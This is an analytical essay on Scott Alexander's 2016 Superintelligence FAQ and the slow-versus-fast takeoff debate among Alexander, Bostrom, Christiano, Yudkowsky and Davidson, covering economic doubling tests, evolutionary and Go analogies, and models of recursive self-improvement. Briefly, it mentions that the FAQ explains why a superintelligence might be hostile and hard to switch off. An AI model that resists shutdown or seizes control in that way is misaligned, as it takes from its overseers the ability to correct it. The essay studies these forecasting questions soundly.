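# Scott Alexander's Superintelligence FAQ and the gradualist case against fast takeoff

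## What the FAQ claims about takeoff, and what "slow" and "fast" mean

A superintelligence is a mind much more intelligent than any human, and the term usually refers to a hypothetical future AI. People who take the prospect seriously have long disagreed about when AI will match human ability and how quickly it will go from below human level to far above it. This passage is called takeoff, and on different accounts it could last a century, a year or a few days.

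Scott Alexander (2016), a psychiatrist then known for the blog Slate Star Codex, wrote *Superintelligence FAQ* as an introduction for newcomers. He posted it on 20 September 2016 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and, increasingly, AI. He loosely adapted its explanations from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. After the part on takeoff, much of the FAQ explains why a superintelligence might turn out hostile and why nobody could easily switch it off.

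LessWrong later added two editor's notes. In the first, the editor warns that the FAQ is several years out of date and leaves out systems like GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, but still recommends it to laymen. In the second, next to Alexander's remarks on how limited AI was in 2016, the editor says that GPT-4 writes computer programs and poetry, and outscores 89% of humans on the SAT, the LSAT and the bar exam. A commenter who routinely recommended the FAQ was still giving it to laymen in 2023 but wished someone would write a newer one.

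The FAQ's discussion of takeoff answers an objection that sounded like common sense in 2016, that it is too early to worry because AIs aren't even as smart as rats. Alexander begins his reply with "Maybe" and grants that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten a human champion at the board game Go that spring, had nothing like people's flexible intelligence, and that no AI could pass a first-grade reading test. He also quotes the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars". Alexander responds with a survey in which AI scientists on average expected human-level AI as early as 2040, and with the possibility that progress speeds up sharply around human level. Ng's point is that superintelligence is far away, but if most of the progress comes late and quickly, the weakness of today's AI is poor evidence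 that there will be a long warning.

### The three scenarios

To illustrate a slow takeoff, Alexander invents an extended IQ scale, with a warning in capitals that IQ does not work this way. Rats score 10, chimps 30, the "village idiot" 60, average humans 100 and Einstein 200, and computers gain two points a year. They match rats in 2020, chimps in 2035, the village idiot in 2050, average humans in 2070 and Einstein in 2120. By 2190 they score 340, as far above Einstein as Einstein is above the village idiot. (At two points a year, the climb from rat to chimp takes ten years, not fifteen, so every date after the first is five years late, but this doesn't affect the argument.) In this scenario, people notice the trend decades ahead. For fifty years after AI reaches the human average, some humans are still smarter than the machines and can test them, reprogram them and build institutions around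 them.

In the moderate scenario, AI improves slowly for decades and then very quickly. AIs in 2020 are good at a few simple games. They get better at translation and driving, and by 2047 a few show something like the abilities of a young child. In late 2065 they are still less intelligent than a smart adult, but in 2066 they are far smarter than Einstein. Alexander got these dates by adding fifty years to the history of computer Go, and he reaches a similarly quick finish by changing the spacing between levels on his IQ ladder.

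In the FAQ, a fast takeoff means the same progress happens in days or weeks. Alexander gives no dates for it. He thinks it could happen if someone moved a human-level program onto a much bigger computer, or if AI began improving AI, with each gain speeding up the next.

He offers all three as illustrations and attaches no probabilities to them. He also uses the labels loosely. He promises in the introduction to explain a "hard takeoff", but mostly writes "fast" in the answers. When he turns to practical consequences, he groups "moderate or hard" together and contrasts them with slow, which is the distinction that matters for his purposes.

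Bostrom had drawn the categories slightly differently. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on the question, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. His clock starts when AI reaches human level and stops at radical superintelligence, while Alexander's starts earlier, somewhere below human level. Bostrom's "fast" is also faster. A takeoff of three weeks is fast for Alexander and falls into a gap between Bostrom's categories. These are small differences, and both men are timing the same kind of thing, a climb in ability. Bostrom goes further than Alexander on likelihood: he concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks likely, though he can't exclude a slow one. (The summary's own author did not think the argument held.)

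### Christiano's "slow"

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses the same word for something else. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, contrasts a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration spread widely. To turn the contrast into something one could check, he looks at world output. Takeoff is slow if output completes a doubling over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.)

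An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, and one that doubles in one year grows 100%. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, as Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), or just under 3% growth a year. So even Christiano's "slow" takeoff includes a period in which the world economy grows almost seven times as fast as it does today.

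By this test, nearly all of economic history has been slow, including the Industrial Revolution. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched estimates of world output for a doubling not preceded by one at most four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Records from those millennia are sparse, so neither exception deserves much weight.

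The definition reflects Christiano's expectation that somebody will build a slightly worse version of the strongest AI first, and that the worse version will have nearly as much effect on growth and military power. Such a takeoff is continuous, but it can still be quick. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, gives an example in which AI can fully substitute for human workers and its output triples every year. If humans produce about one unit a year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from one unit to three, which takes the total from two to four. Four years before that year began, AI produced only about 1% of what humans did, so total output went from roughly one unit to two over those four years, and ordinary human growth carries it past a full doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though AI output grew 81-fold in four years.

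A takeoff can be fast on one scale and slow on the other, because Alexander measures the time between levels of ability, while Christiano looks at the order in which economic doublings happen. The scenarios in this table are invented.

| Course of events | On the FAQ's scale | By Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|
| AI climbs two IQ points a year; economic growth speeds up over many decades | Slow | Slow |
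| Weaker AI helps output double between 2060 and 2064; AI goes from below a smart adult to far beyond Einstein in 2065–66; output doubles within 2067 | Moderate | Slow |
| Output still grows 3% a year in 2065; AI makes the same leap in 2065–66; output doubles within 2067 | Moderate | Fast |
| Output still grows 3% a year; AI makes the leap in two weeks; output doubles within the next year | Fast | Fast |

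The second and third rows contain the same leap in ability but differ in whether weaker AI had already changed the economy. Even a two-week leap would count as slow under Christiano's test if a four-year doubling had come first.

Real forecasts also fall in the second row, a moderate takeoff on the FAQ's scale. Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023) describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later. Yet Davidson was modelling what Alexander and others had been calling "slow takeoff", a name Davidson considers a misnomer. Alexander compares this kind of takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still dangerous. A later post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe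 even faster takeoff, actually"*, complains that people will predictably hear "slow" as "a long way off", and suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead. The complaint is fair, because if weaker AI transforms the world first, the upheaval starts earlier, however quickly the most advanced AI then improves.

### Why the speed matters

In the FAQ, Alexander says the speed of takeoff matters because it determines how much time people will have to prepare. If takeoff lasts decades or centuries, people can leave the problem for later, and planning now would be as silly as Ng said, because the people of 2070 will have far more to plan with. If it lasts a few years or less, nobody will have time to solve the problem once it arrives, so the work has to be done beforehand. This is a large concession, because it makes the case for acting in 2016 depend on takeoff not being slow.

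He then works through the Mars joke with numbers. Suppose Mars can hold 10 billion people, 100 colonists arrive, their number doubles every twenty years, and nobody worries until the planet is 75% full. Alexander calculates that people start worrying after 458 years and Mars fills up after 464, which leaves six years to act. Those figures are wrong. Growing from 100 people to 7.5 billion takes about 26.2 doublings, or 523 years, and reaching 10 billion takes about 26.6, or 532 years. (Starting with 1,000 colonists would give 457 and 465, so he may have misplaced a zero.) His point still holds, because the colonists would have only a little over eight years to act after more than five centuries without worrying.

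But the Martian example doesn't quite support Alexander's point, because the population grows at the same rate throughout. The colonists get into trouble because they chose such a late warning sign. If they had started worrying at 1% of capacity, they would have had 133 years before reaching the limit. The example is a reason to choose early warning signs under any steady exponential trend, even one that takes centuries, and this conflicts with Alexander's concession that a slow takeoff would let everybody wait.

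For Christiano, the question is whether weaker AI will already have transformed the world when the strongest systems arrive. In 2022, Alexander described how the answer affects preparation. If the world has been transformed, it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation is desperate, and people can test AIs slightly below human level and involve governments. But the outcome then depends on the usual competition among states and companies, with no one in control of it. If the world has not been transformed, conventional opinion still puts powerful AI thirty years away when it appears. Researchers must have worked out beforehand, without any trial and error, how to make it pursue the right goals, and whoever builds it first has complete control over what happens next. Alexander concludes that the slower the takeoff one expects, the less one should worry about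 getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more one should work on steering governments and companies.

In the FAQ, a "slow" takeoff means the problem can wait, but Christiano's use of "slow" doesn't imply this, because the four-year doubling could begin soon. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### The persuasion experiment

Alexander also tried to find out whether essays like his change anyone's mind. Two days after the FAQ went up on LessWrong, he posted *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016) on his blog. He explained that he had been trying to write a persuasive essay on AI risk and wanted to know whether an existing one was better. He invited everybody to take part, especially people who thought the whole subject was stupid.

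About three thousand readers took part, Alexander reported the following month in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. The last digit of each person's birth date decided which of five essays they read. Four were about AI risk, including a draft of the FAQ, and the fifth was a placebo by the physicist Sean Carroll on whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and 67% of readers had no idea whose essay they had. Roughly half answered the questions both before and after reading, so that he could check whether their first answers anchored their second, which they didn't appear to do.

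Overall concern about AI risk rose by half a point on a ten-point scale. The four AI essays beat the placebo by a statistically significant margin, but did not differ significantly from one another. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later, though a commenter counted 3,627 people in the first round and only 2,347 in the second. The participants were readers of a blog whose author worried about AI, and only about 2% had never heard of the debate. Another commenter suggested that some of the shift was politeness towards a writer who was plainly trying to convince them. Alexander answered that some participants had complained they couldn't see what their essay had to do with AI. This suggests that not everyone recognised the placebo, but it doesn't rule out politeness. The result also measures only whether such essays persuade people, which they could do even if their claims were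 false.

Two of the questions were about takeoff. Readers rated how likely human-level AI was to become superintelligent within one year, averaging 4.8 out of 10 before reading and 5.2 after. For thirty years, the average was 7.3 both times. Alexander treated the answers as steps in an argument and identified two weak ones, human-level AI arriving this century and fast takeoff, but added that the argument didn't strictly need either. The thirty-year answer supports him less than it seems to, because a thirty-year takeoff would count as slow in the FAQ, and he had said people could leave slow takeoffs for later.

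## Arguments from evolution, Go and earlier technologies

Alexander argues for a moderate takeoff partly by criticizing the assumptions of his own slow scenario. On that scenario's IQ scale in *Superintelligence FAQ*, a computer takes thirty-five years to get from chimp to average human and fifty more to reach Einstein. He thinks this is ridiculous from an evolutionary perspective. It took about fifty million years and major redesigns of several brain structures for the first rat-like creatures to evolve into chimps. Getting from chimps to humans took about five million years and very minor changes. Getting from the average human to Einstein took no evolution, since the difference is just random variation in existing human brains.

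So he draws up a second scale and starts computers at rat level in 2020 again, still gaining two points a year. (The dates are his, and so are the scores except for the 110, which follows from his date of 2060.)

| Level | First ladder | Reached in | Second ladder | Reached in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimp | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
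| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |
| As far above Einstein as Einstein is above the village idiot | 340 | 2190 | 110 | 2060 |

The step from average human to Einstein takes fifty years on Alexander's first scale and one year on his second. Computers are supposed to gain two points a year on both scales (the first scale's dates contain a five-year slip between rat and chimp), so the second takeoff is quick only because he moved the top levels closer together. He needs to show that computers would climb the second scale at an even pace, which would require AI researchers to find hard roughly what evolution found hard. He doesn't argue for this. He also doesn't keep to his own evolutionary timescale. If thirty points represent the fifty million years between rat and chimp, the five million years between chimp and human should get three points, but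 he gives them thirty-eight.

### Chess and Go

Alexander's other evidence is the history of computer Go. In 1997 the best program, Handtalk, won a prize of NT$250,000 for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it an eleven-stone head start. As late as September 2015, no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an eighteen-time world champion, by four games to one. By Alexander's count, programs took eighteen years to go from worse than a child to better than anyone, but only six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating a world champion. The full eighteen years is closer to the "decades" of a slow takeoff in the FAQ than to the few years of a moderate one.

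Katja Grace found in AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that chess programs took about four decades to progress from beating beginners to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go programs were improving in much the same way when she wrote, before AlphaGo. AI Impacts estimates that backgammon programs took about two decades.

Less than a year after posting the FAQ on LessWrong, Alexander returned to the question on Slate Star Codex, in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). He quoted his passage about Go and admitted that Grace had taken a broader view and found the opposite. He had got the idea of a narrow human range from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher who had argued for a very fast takeoff since at least 2008. He still found it intuitive, since the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person seemed to him vastly bigger than the gap between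 an ordinary person and Einstein.

Grace answered that human brains can be nearly identical and still perform very differently. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, which can make a brain work worse, just as breaking a random part can make a machine work worse. The ease of breaking a machine tells us very little about how hard it was to design or would be to improve. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes the inference that because humans occupy a narrow band, AI developers will need little effort to cross it. If Grace is right about mutations, that conclusion doesn't follow.

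Alexander thought this left too much unexplained, and tried other ideas. One was that people play chess on brains built for something else, like a child who has a powerful gaming computer but can use it only to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. But brains are built for tasks like driving, and his impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had also stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best. He was most convinced by the idea that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the variation among humans is enormous. He imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimps 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200.

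That is nearly the same as the first ladder, which he had called ridiculous. At two points a year, going from the average human to Einstein again takes fifty years.

Alexander also looked for a measurement of how far apart mice, chimps and humans are in intelligence, and tried the encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The chimp score is five times the mouse score, while the human score is three times the chimp score, so the step from mice to chimps is bigger by ratio. The step from chimps to humans is bigger by subtraction, at five points compared with two. Alexander didn't know which comparison to use, and the scores don't determine which is right.

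A wide human range would make steady progress slow, but it is also a reason to doubt that progress will stay steady. If evolution took brains that far in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once it exists. Alexander compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but can then be made bigger by adding hydrogen. He concedes that nothing in AI looked like this in 2017, when a better chess engine or self-driving car still took a lot of work.

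### Following a trend off a cliff

In the FAQ, Alexander defends the idea of self-improving AI against the charge that he is "just following an exponential trend line off a cliff". He replies more generally that trends that look absurd sometimes turn out to be right, and gives two examples.

The first is the world economy. By Alexander's figures, it was worth about $20 billion in 1 AD and took a thousand years to double, then five hundred, then three hundred. He writes that someone extrapolating in 1800 would have predicted a doubling every ten years or so by the early 21st century and dismissed the result as ridiculous, yet the economy now doubles that fast. This last claim is wrong, since his own *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a doubling time of about 25 years.

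The mistake matters because the trend he is praising had already broken. An exponential trend has a constant doubling time. If doubling times keep shrinking, growth is hyperbolic, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates rose with the size of the economy, and that on this model an economy growing 1% a year would reach infinity in about two centuries. Alexander described how the trend broke in Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), which he based on a conversation with Christiano. For most of history, more people meant more inventions, which meant more food and so more people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster fitted an equation to this loop and, partly as a joke, dated infinite population to Friday, 13 November 2026. The loop failed at about the same time, as people began having fewer children than they could feed, and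 economic doubling times stopped falling. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has fallen since, according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

A forecaster who trusted the trend in 1800 would have been right for another century and a half, but one who trusted it in 1960 would have been wrong. Alexander thinks AI might restart the trend because it could turn money into researchers again, whereas factories and tractors replaced people as workers but couldn't invent anything. This is a serious argument, but it depends on whether AI can do research, and we can't learn that from the old curve.

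His second example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Alexander gives the doubling time as eighteen months and starts from 500 transistors in 1965. He then says the law implied a million by 1990, a hundred million by 2000 and ten billion by 2015, all of which came true. Doubling every eighteen months would have given about 50 million, 5 billion and 5 trillion, so the prediction for 2015 would have been about 500 times too high. His figures fit a doubling every two years, which gives roughly 3 million, 90 million and 17 billion.

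Doubling every two years for half a century is still remarkable, and the sceptics Alexander mocks were wrong. But the doubling was steady, and steady curves are the kind of evidence Christiano favours most.

### The slightly worse version comes first

Christiano expects a slightly worse AI to come first, because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, and he thinks it would affect the world nearly as much. He also makes the argument in terms of investment. If someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that would only transform the world, and make enormous profits for six months.

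The historical record mostly supports the first premise. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* examined 38 trends connected with 21 cases in which a technology might have jumped. It counted a jump as large if it was worth at least a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. Fifteen of the trends had a large jump, but only ten events produced one that clearly broke with the past. Because the researchers went looking for jumps, these figures overstate how common jumps are in technology as a whole.

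Christiano grants that nuclear weapons are an exception. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, he estimates that they took about four years to build and another four to far surpass conventional explosives, at a time when the economy doubled about every twenty years. He thinks physics explains this speed. There are only a few kinds of energy to release, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear, and a chain reaction makes it hard to build a bomb that is worse in any way except being more expensive. He thinks the case for a jump is much stronger for nuclear weapons than for any other technology.

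Even the atomic bomb was less abrupt by some measures. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* equates the jump in explosive power per kilogram to about 7,000 years of earlier progress, but finds no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. Christiano roughly estimates that atomic bombing cost about as much as firebombing during the war, and a tenth as much by 1950. One commenter objected that cost was the wrong measure, since destroying a city used to take a campaign and now took one aeroplane. I think that's right for military purposes, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to judge AI by its economic effect alone.

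### Chimps and humans

In a chat log, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section and objected most strongly to the second premise. He argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His main example was that chimps have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

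In the 2022 post, Alexander explains the appeal of this example. The step from rhesus monkey to chimp and the step from chimp to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. He also scales evolutionary time to the history of AI. If the 500 million years since the Cambrian correspond to the years since 1955, the seven million years between chimps and humans correspond to about one year. A chimp-level AI probably couldn't double the economy, so going from there to human level in a year would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Alexander rightly calls the comparison "very very unlikely and forced".

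Christiano admits that the evolution analogy is awkward for him. He replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for science, technology or the ability to build a culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unmade for millions of years. AI developers do select for usefulness, and he argues that they will make such changes as soon as they find them. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because the chief executive had been strangely uninterested in profit.

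The later post *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures argument". According to a commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, simple, powerful changes to chimps probably existed, since humans evolved, so the argument depends on whether human developers would overlook the equivalent changes to their AIs.

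Yudkowsky concedes that progress should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for generality. But he thinks human evolution shows something about what is possible. Evolution selected our ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear plants. He argues that since humans differ from chimps by relatively few genes, some small change must add many abilities at once. AI researchers might stumble on it before weaker systems have had time to transform the economy.

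Christiano expects developers to find generality early, while their systems are still weak, because they will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it. Yudkowsky calls this very plausible but insufficient. Someone could give the first weakly general system a hundred times more computing power, and nothing in Christiano's argument guarantees that it would then take years to become dangerous. This is a fair objection to treating slow takeoff as proven, but it doesn't make a sudden leap likely. The existence of humans shows only that such a change is possible, and is little evidence of when engineers looking for it would find it.

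### Smooth on which measure?

Yudkowsky's other reply is that a technology can have abrupt effects even when progress in it is smooth on the right measure. The first nuclear pile in Chicago was almost critical an hour before it went critical, but it was of little use then.

Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal about improvement on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms all of society. The rate of progress is the same throughout, but people can confirm this only later, once they have worked out what to measure. The example also shows that the spacing of a ladder is, by itself, weak evidence of how fast an AI will climb it. An AI that triples its score every year would climb the FAQ's first ladder, the supposedly slow one, from rat to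 Einstein in under three years.

Yudkowsky and Christiano differ most plainly over how to measure progress in the case of AlphaGo. Yudkowsky looks at playing strength over time and sees a program that broke the trend with few new ideas. Christiano would plot Elo, a standard rating of players' strength, against research spending as well as time. A single programmer had done most of the work on Zen, an earlier Go program, before DeepMind put a large team on the problem. Christiano says he would expect a jump when a big laboratory takes over from an individual, and he thinks this one was worth only a few years of progress. He doesn't expect such easy gains in an industry that has already invested enormous sums. He also admitted that he didn't know in much detail what had happened in Go, so his spending curve was largely a prediction.

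The writer Gwern, in a comment Alexander quotes, objected to treating AlphaGo in hindsight as part of a smooth trend. The older search methods had stalled, and progress continued only because somebody found a new method. Alexander accepts that such discoveries deserve credit, but thinks progress could still be gradual and predictable overall. However, a trend that becomes visible only afterwards gives little warning to someone preparing for AI.

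Alexander's overall verdict on the debate was "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's version of slow takeoff a 69% chance, about four points lower than before the debate, and respondents to an informal survey also moved towards Yudkowsky. Alexander said, however, that Christiano had convinced him not to put too much weight on the chimp analogy, and noted that Yudkowsky kept returning to it despite wanting to stop arguing from analogies.

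This removes most of the support for the FAQ's second ladder. Alexander based its spacing on how long evolution spent on each step, but if evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability, its timetable is a poor guide to how long engineers will need. This doesn't show that the first ladder is right, because he made up its spacing too. The one-year step from average human to Einstein didn't depend on the comparison with chimps, but the best evidence about it in 2016 came from chess and Go, where programs had taken decades to cross the human range.

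## Calculations and models of self-improvement

Alexander also bases a case for a fast takeoff on the size of computers, which doesn't depend on his examples of chimps or Go. In *Superintelligence FAQ* he notes that AlphaGo used about 0.5 petaflops in its championship match, while China's TaihuLight, then the world's fastest supercomputer, could reach almost 100. (A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second, not a trillion as he writes.) If Google built a human-level AI on a computer like AlphaGo's and the Chinese government moved the program to TaihuLight, the AI would have about two hundred times as much computing power.

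The AI might become more intelligent on the bigger machine. Alexander argues that brain size correlates with intelligence, both across species and among people, and that evolution seems to have made humans mainly by giving them more neurons. He thinks a jump from IQ 100 to 20,000 is a stretch, but finds 200 or 300 conceivable. Part of his evidence is that complicated new algorithms could not have evolved in the few hundred thousand years he puts between australopithecines and modern humans. But australopithecines lived millions of years ago, so evolution had much more time than he allows.

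The AI might instead have the same thoughts two hundred times faster. If it makes one revolutionary breakthrough every five years on AlphaGo's hardware, it makes one every nine days on TaihuLight, which Alexander rounds to a week. He adds that the top supercomputer of 2016 was a hundred times faster than that of 2006, and another such decade would cut the wait to about two hours. This assumes the program speeds up in proportion to the hardware. TaihuLight got its power from millions of processor cores working in parallel, which help only if the program can divide its work among them.

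### The breakthrough loop

Alexander then has the AI study AI instead of physics, and use each discovery to improve itself. It starts on 1 January at forty breakthroughs a year, or one every 9.125 days, which is exactly five years divided by two hundred. Each breakthrough makes it 10% faster, so the second takes 8.3 days, the third 7.5, and so on. Infinitely many of these gaps add up to a finite time:

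9.125 × (1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + …) = 9.125 × 11 ≈ 100 days

Alexander has the AI making a breakthrough every second by late on 29 March, a little sooner than a 10% gain in speed per breakthrough implies. His date fits gaps between breakthroughs that shrink by 10% each time and total about 90 days, but a 10% gain in speed shortens each gap by only 9.1%.

This growth is hyperbolic, like von Foerster's population curve, though Alexander calls it exponential. The AI's speed doubles after about 50 days, again after another 25, and again after another 12 or 13. By the time it makes a breakthrough every second, it is running almost 800,000 times as fast as on 1 January, on the same computer. Alexander allows that some physical limit would stop the loop, but gives no reason to think the AI could get that fast before reaching it.

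Without TaihuLight, the first gap is five years, the first two breakthroughs take nine and a half years, and the whole series takes 5 × 11 = 55 years. That is a slow takeoff on the FAQ's scale, so the self-improvement in this example is fast only because the hardware has made everything two hundred times faster. The argument depends on what people now call a hardware overhang, meaning existing computing power that a new AI program could use at once.

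Christiano replies to such arguments that before anyone scales up a powerful model, somebody will have trained a weaker one at the larger scale. If more computing power makes AI much better, developers have a strong reason to use the biggest computers from the start. In that case, someone would have been running a useful AI program on TaihuLight well before Google's program reached human level on a machine two hundred times smaller.

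### When breakthroughs get harder

Alexander's loop also assumes that the hundredth breakthrough is as easy as the first. Researchers usually make the easiest discoveries first, so each breakthrough might need a fixed percentage more work than the last while still adding 10% to the AI's speed.

| Extra work for each breakthrough | First gap of nine days | First gap of five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | Limit after 100 days | Limit after 55 years |
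| 5% | Limit after 200 days | Limit after 110 years |
| 10% | One every nine days indefinitely | One every five years indefinitely |
| 20% | Twentieth later gap is 52 days, and growing | Twentieth later gap is 28 years, and growing |

At 10%, the two effects cancel out and growth is exponential. At 20%, the loop eventually fizzles out, but on the faster machine the AI still makes 21 breakthroughs in the first seventeen months and ends up seven times as fast as it began.

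Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to estimate where this threshold actually lies. It assumes that AI can already do all AI research and that hardware is fixed, then examines whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. The answer depends on a parameter r, the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of the total research done on it. At r = 1, each doubling in quality needs twice as much research as the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so it takes just as long. Above 1 the doublings speed up, and below 1 they slow down. Alexander's loop has an r of about 2 if each breakthrough needs 5% more work than the last, and about 0.5 if it needs 20% more.

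The parameter comes from a standard economic model of innovation, which Epoch AI sets out in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of the software, E is research effort, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and θ is a constant. If AIs do all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as the software improves only if λ is greater than β. The ratio r is λ divided by β.

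Software can improve quickly even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Forethought calculates that if the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next three take 41, 55 and 74 days, and software improves about thirtyfold within a year. If r is 3, those three doublings take 19, 12 and 8 days.

Estimates of r suggest acceleration but are inconclusive. Forethought reports a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and an estimate of 0.8 for computer chess. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, but two of the three uncertainty ranges extend below 1. They also warn that computing power was growing rapidly in the years these figures cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from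 bigger computers, in which case r would be lower on fixed hardware.

If r stays at those central values and nothing else slows progress, Chan and colleagues find that AI progress becomes ten times faster after about seventeen months. The first doubling takes 4.5 months at today's pace, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. At that rate, the entire infinite series of doublings would take about nineteen months, compared with 100 days in the FAQ. This is a moderate takeoff on Alexander's scale, although a sudden influx of AI researchers could shorten the first doubling and all later ones.

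### Mediocre self-improvement comes first

In a passage that Alexander quotes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano says that using powerful AI to develop better AI "will lead to runaway growth". But he expects AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that is great at it. AI would first help research slightly, then speed it up significantly, and only then radically. The AI in Alexander's FAQ example skips the earlier stages, going straight from contributing nothing to AI research to doing it at two hundred times human speed.

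Yudkowsky thinks this relies too much on past growth rates. In 2013 he described an argument with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected Moore's Law to continue at its usual pace even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine minds running a million times as fast as ours, which could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and all the thinking one person could do between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing in under 21 hours. He asked whether such minds would still need eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips. Dividing eighteen months by a million gives 47 seconds, though Alexander concedes that other inputs would limit progress long before that.

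This is a good reply to anyone who treats Moore's Law as a law of nature, because the doubling time depended on how fast human engineers could think. It is less effective against Christiano, who expects growth to accelerate and would ask what minds ten times as fast as human ones had achieved in the meantime.

Yudkowsky's other answer is that self-improvement has a threshold, like the chain reaction in the Chicago nuclear pile. A chain reaction dies out with a multiplication factor of 0.999 but grows exponentially with a factor of 1.001. Alexander found the metaphor confusing because any AI that can keep improving itself seemed to him critical in some sense. But diminishing returns do create a threshold. Progress in Alexander's loop eventually runs away if each breakthrough needs 9% more work than the last, and eventually dies out if each needs 11% more.

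However, it takes a long time to tell these two cases apart. After ten breakthroughs, or about three months, the nine-day gap has become 8.3 days in the first case and 10 in the second. Nuclear explosions are sudden because each generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but a research loop just above the threshold, with nine days or five years between steps, would give plenty of warning. Yudkowsky's result requires an AI to jump well past the threshold or already be running very fast when it crosses.

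Alexander sided with Christiano. He thought the loop had already begun with Codex, an OpenAI program that helped people write code. He pointed to laboratories where interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems, in answer to an objection Yudkowsky might raise, that no AI can do two-thirds of groundbreaking research without being able to do all of it. He thought that a long gap in which better AI gives no extra help, followed by superintelligence, was a specific prediction that required its own evidence.

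### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy quantifies this gradual handover from human to AI researchers. It measures progress in "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Davidson guesses that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though he considers anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. In the model, crossing this gap takes about twelve years with rising investment but no help from AI, and five years when AI does a growing share of the research.

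Davidson's median of about three years comes from running the model many times with different assumptions. A tenth of the runs take less than 0.8 years and a tenth take more than 12.5. He expects superintelligence within one to twelve months of full automation, because automation would multiply the effort going into software more than tenfold, and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

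Much of the speed comes from a new kind of hardware overhang. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer who has trained a human-level AI can immediately run an enormous number of copies. Alexander's 2023 review of the model quotes a sample calculation in which a tenth of the computers used for a four-month training run are enough for 100 million copies. If doubling the quality of AI software takes four million researcher-years by then, the copies would need about two weeks, although the calculation gives a month. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could already do the work of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI takes no more computing power to run than today's systems.

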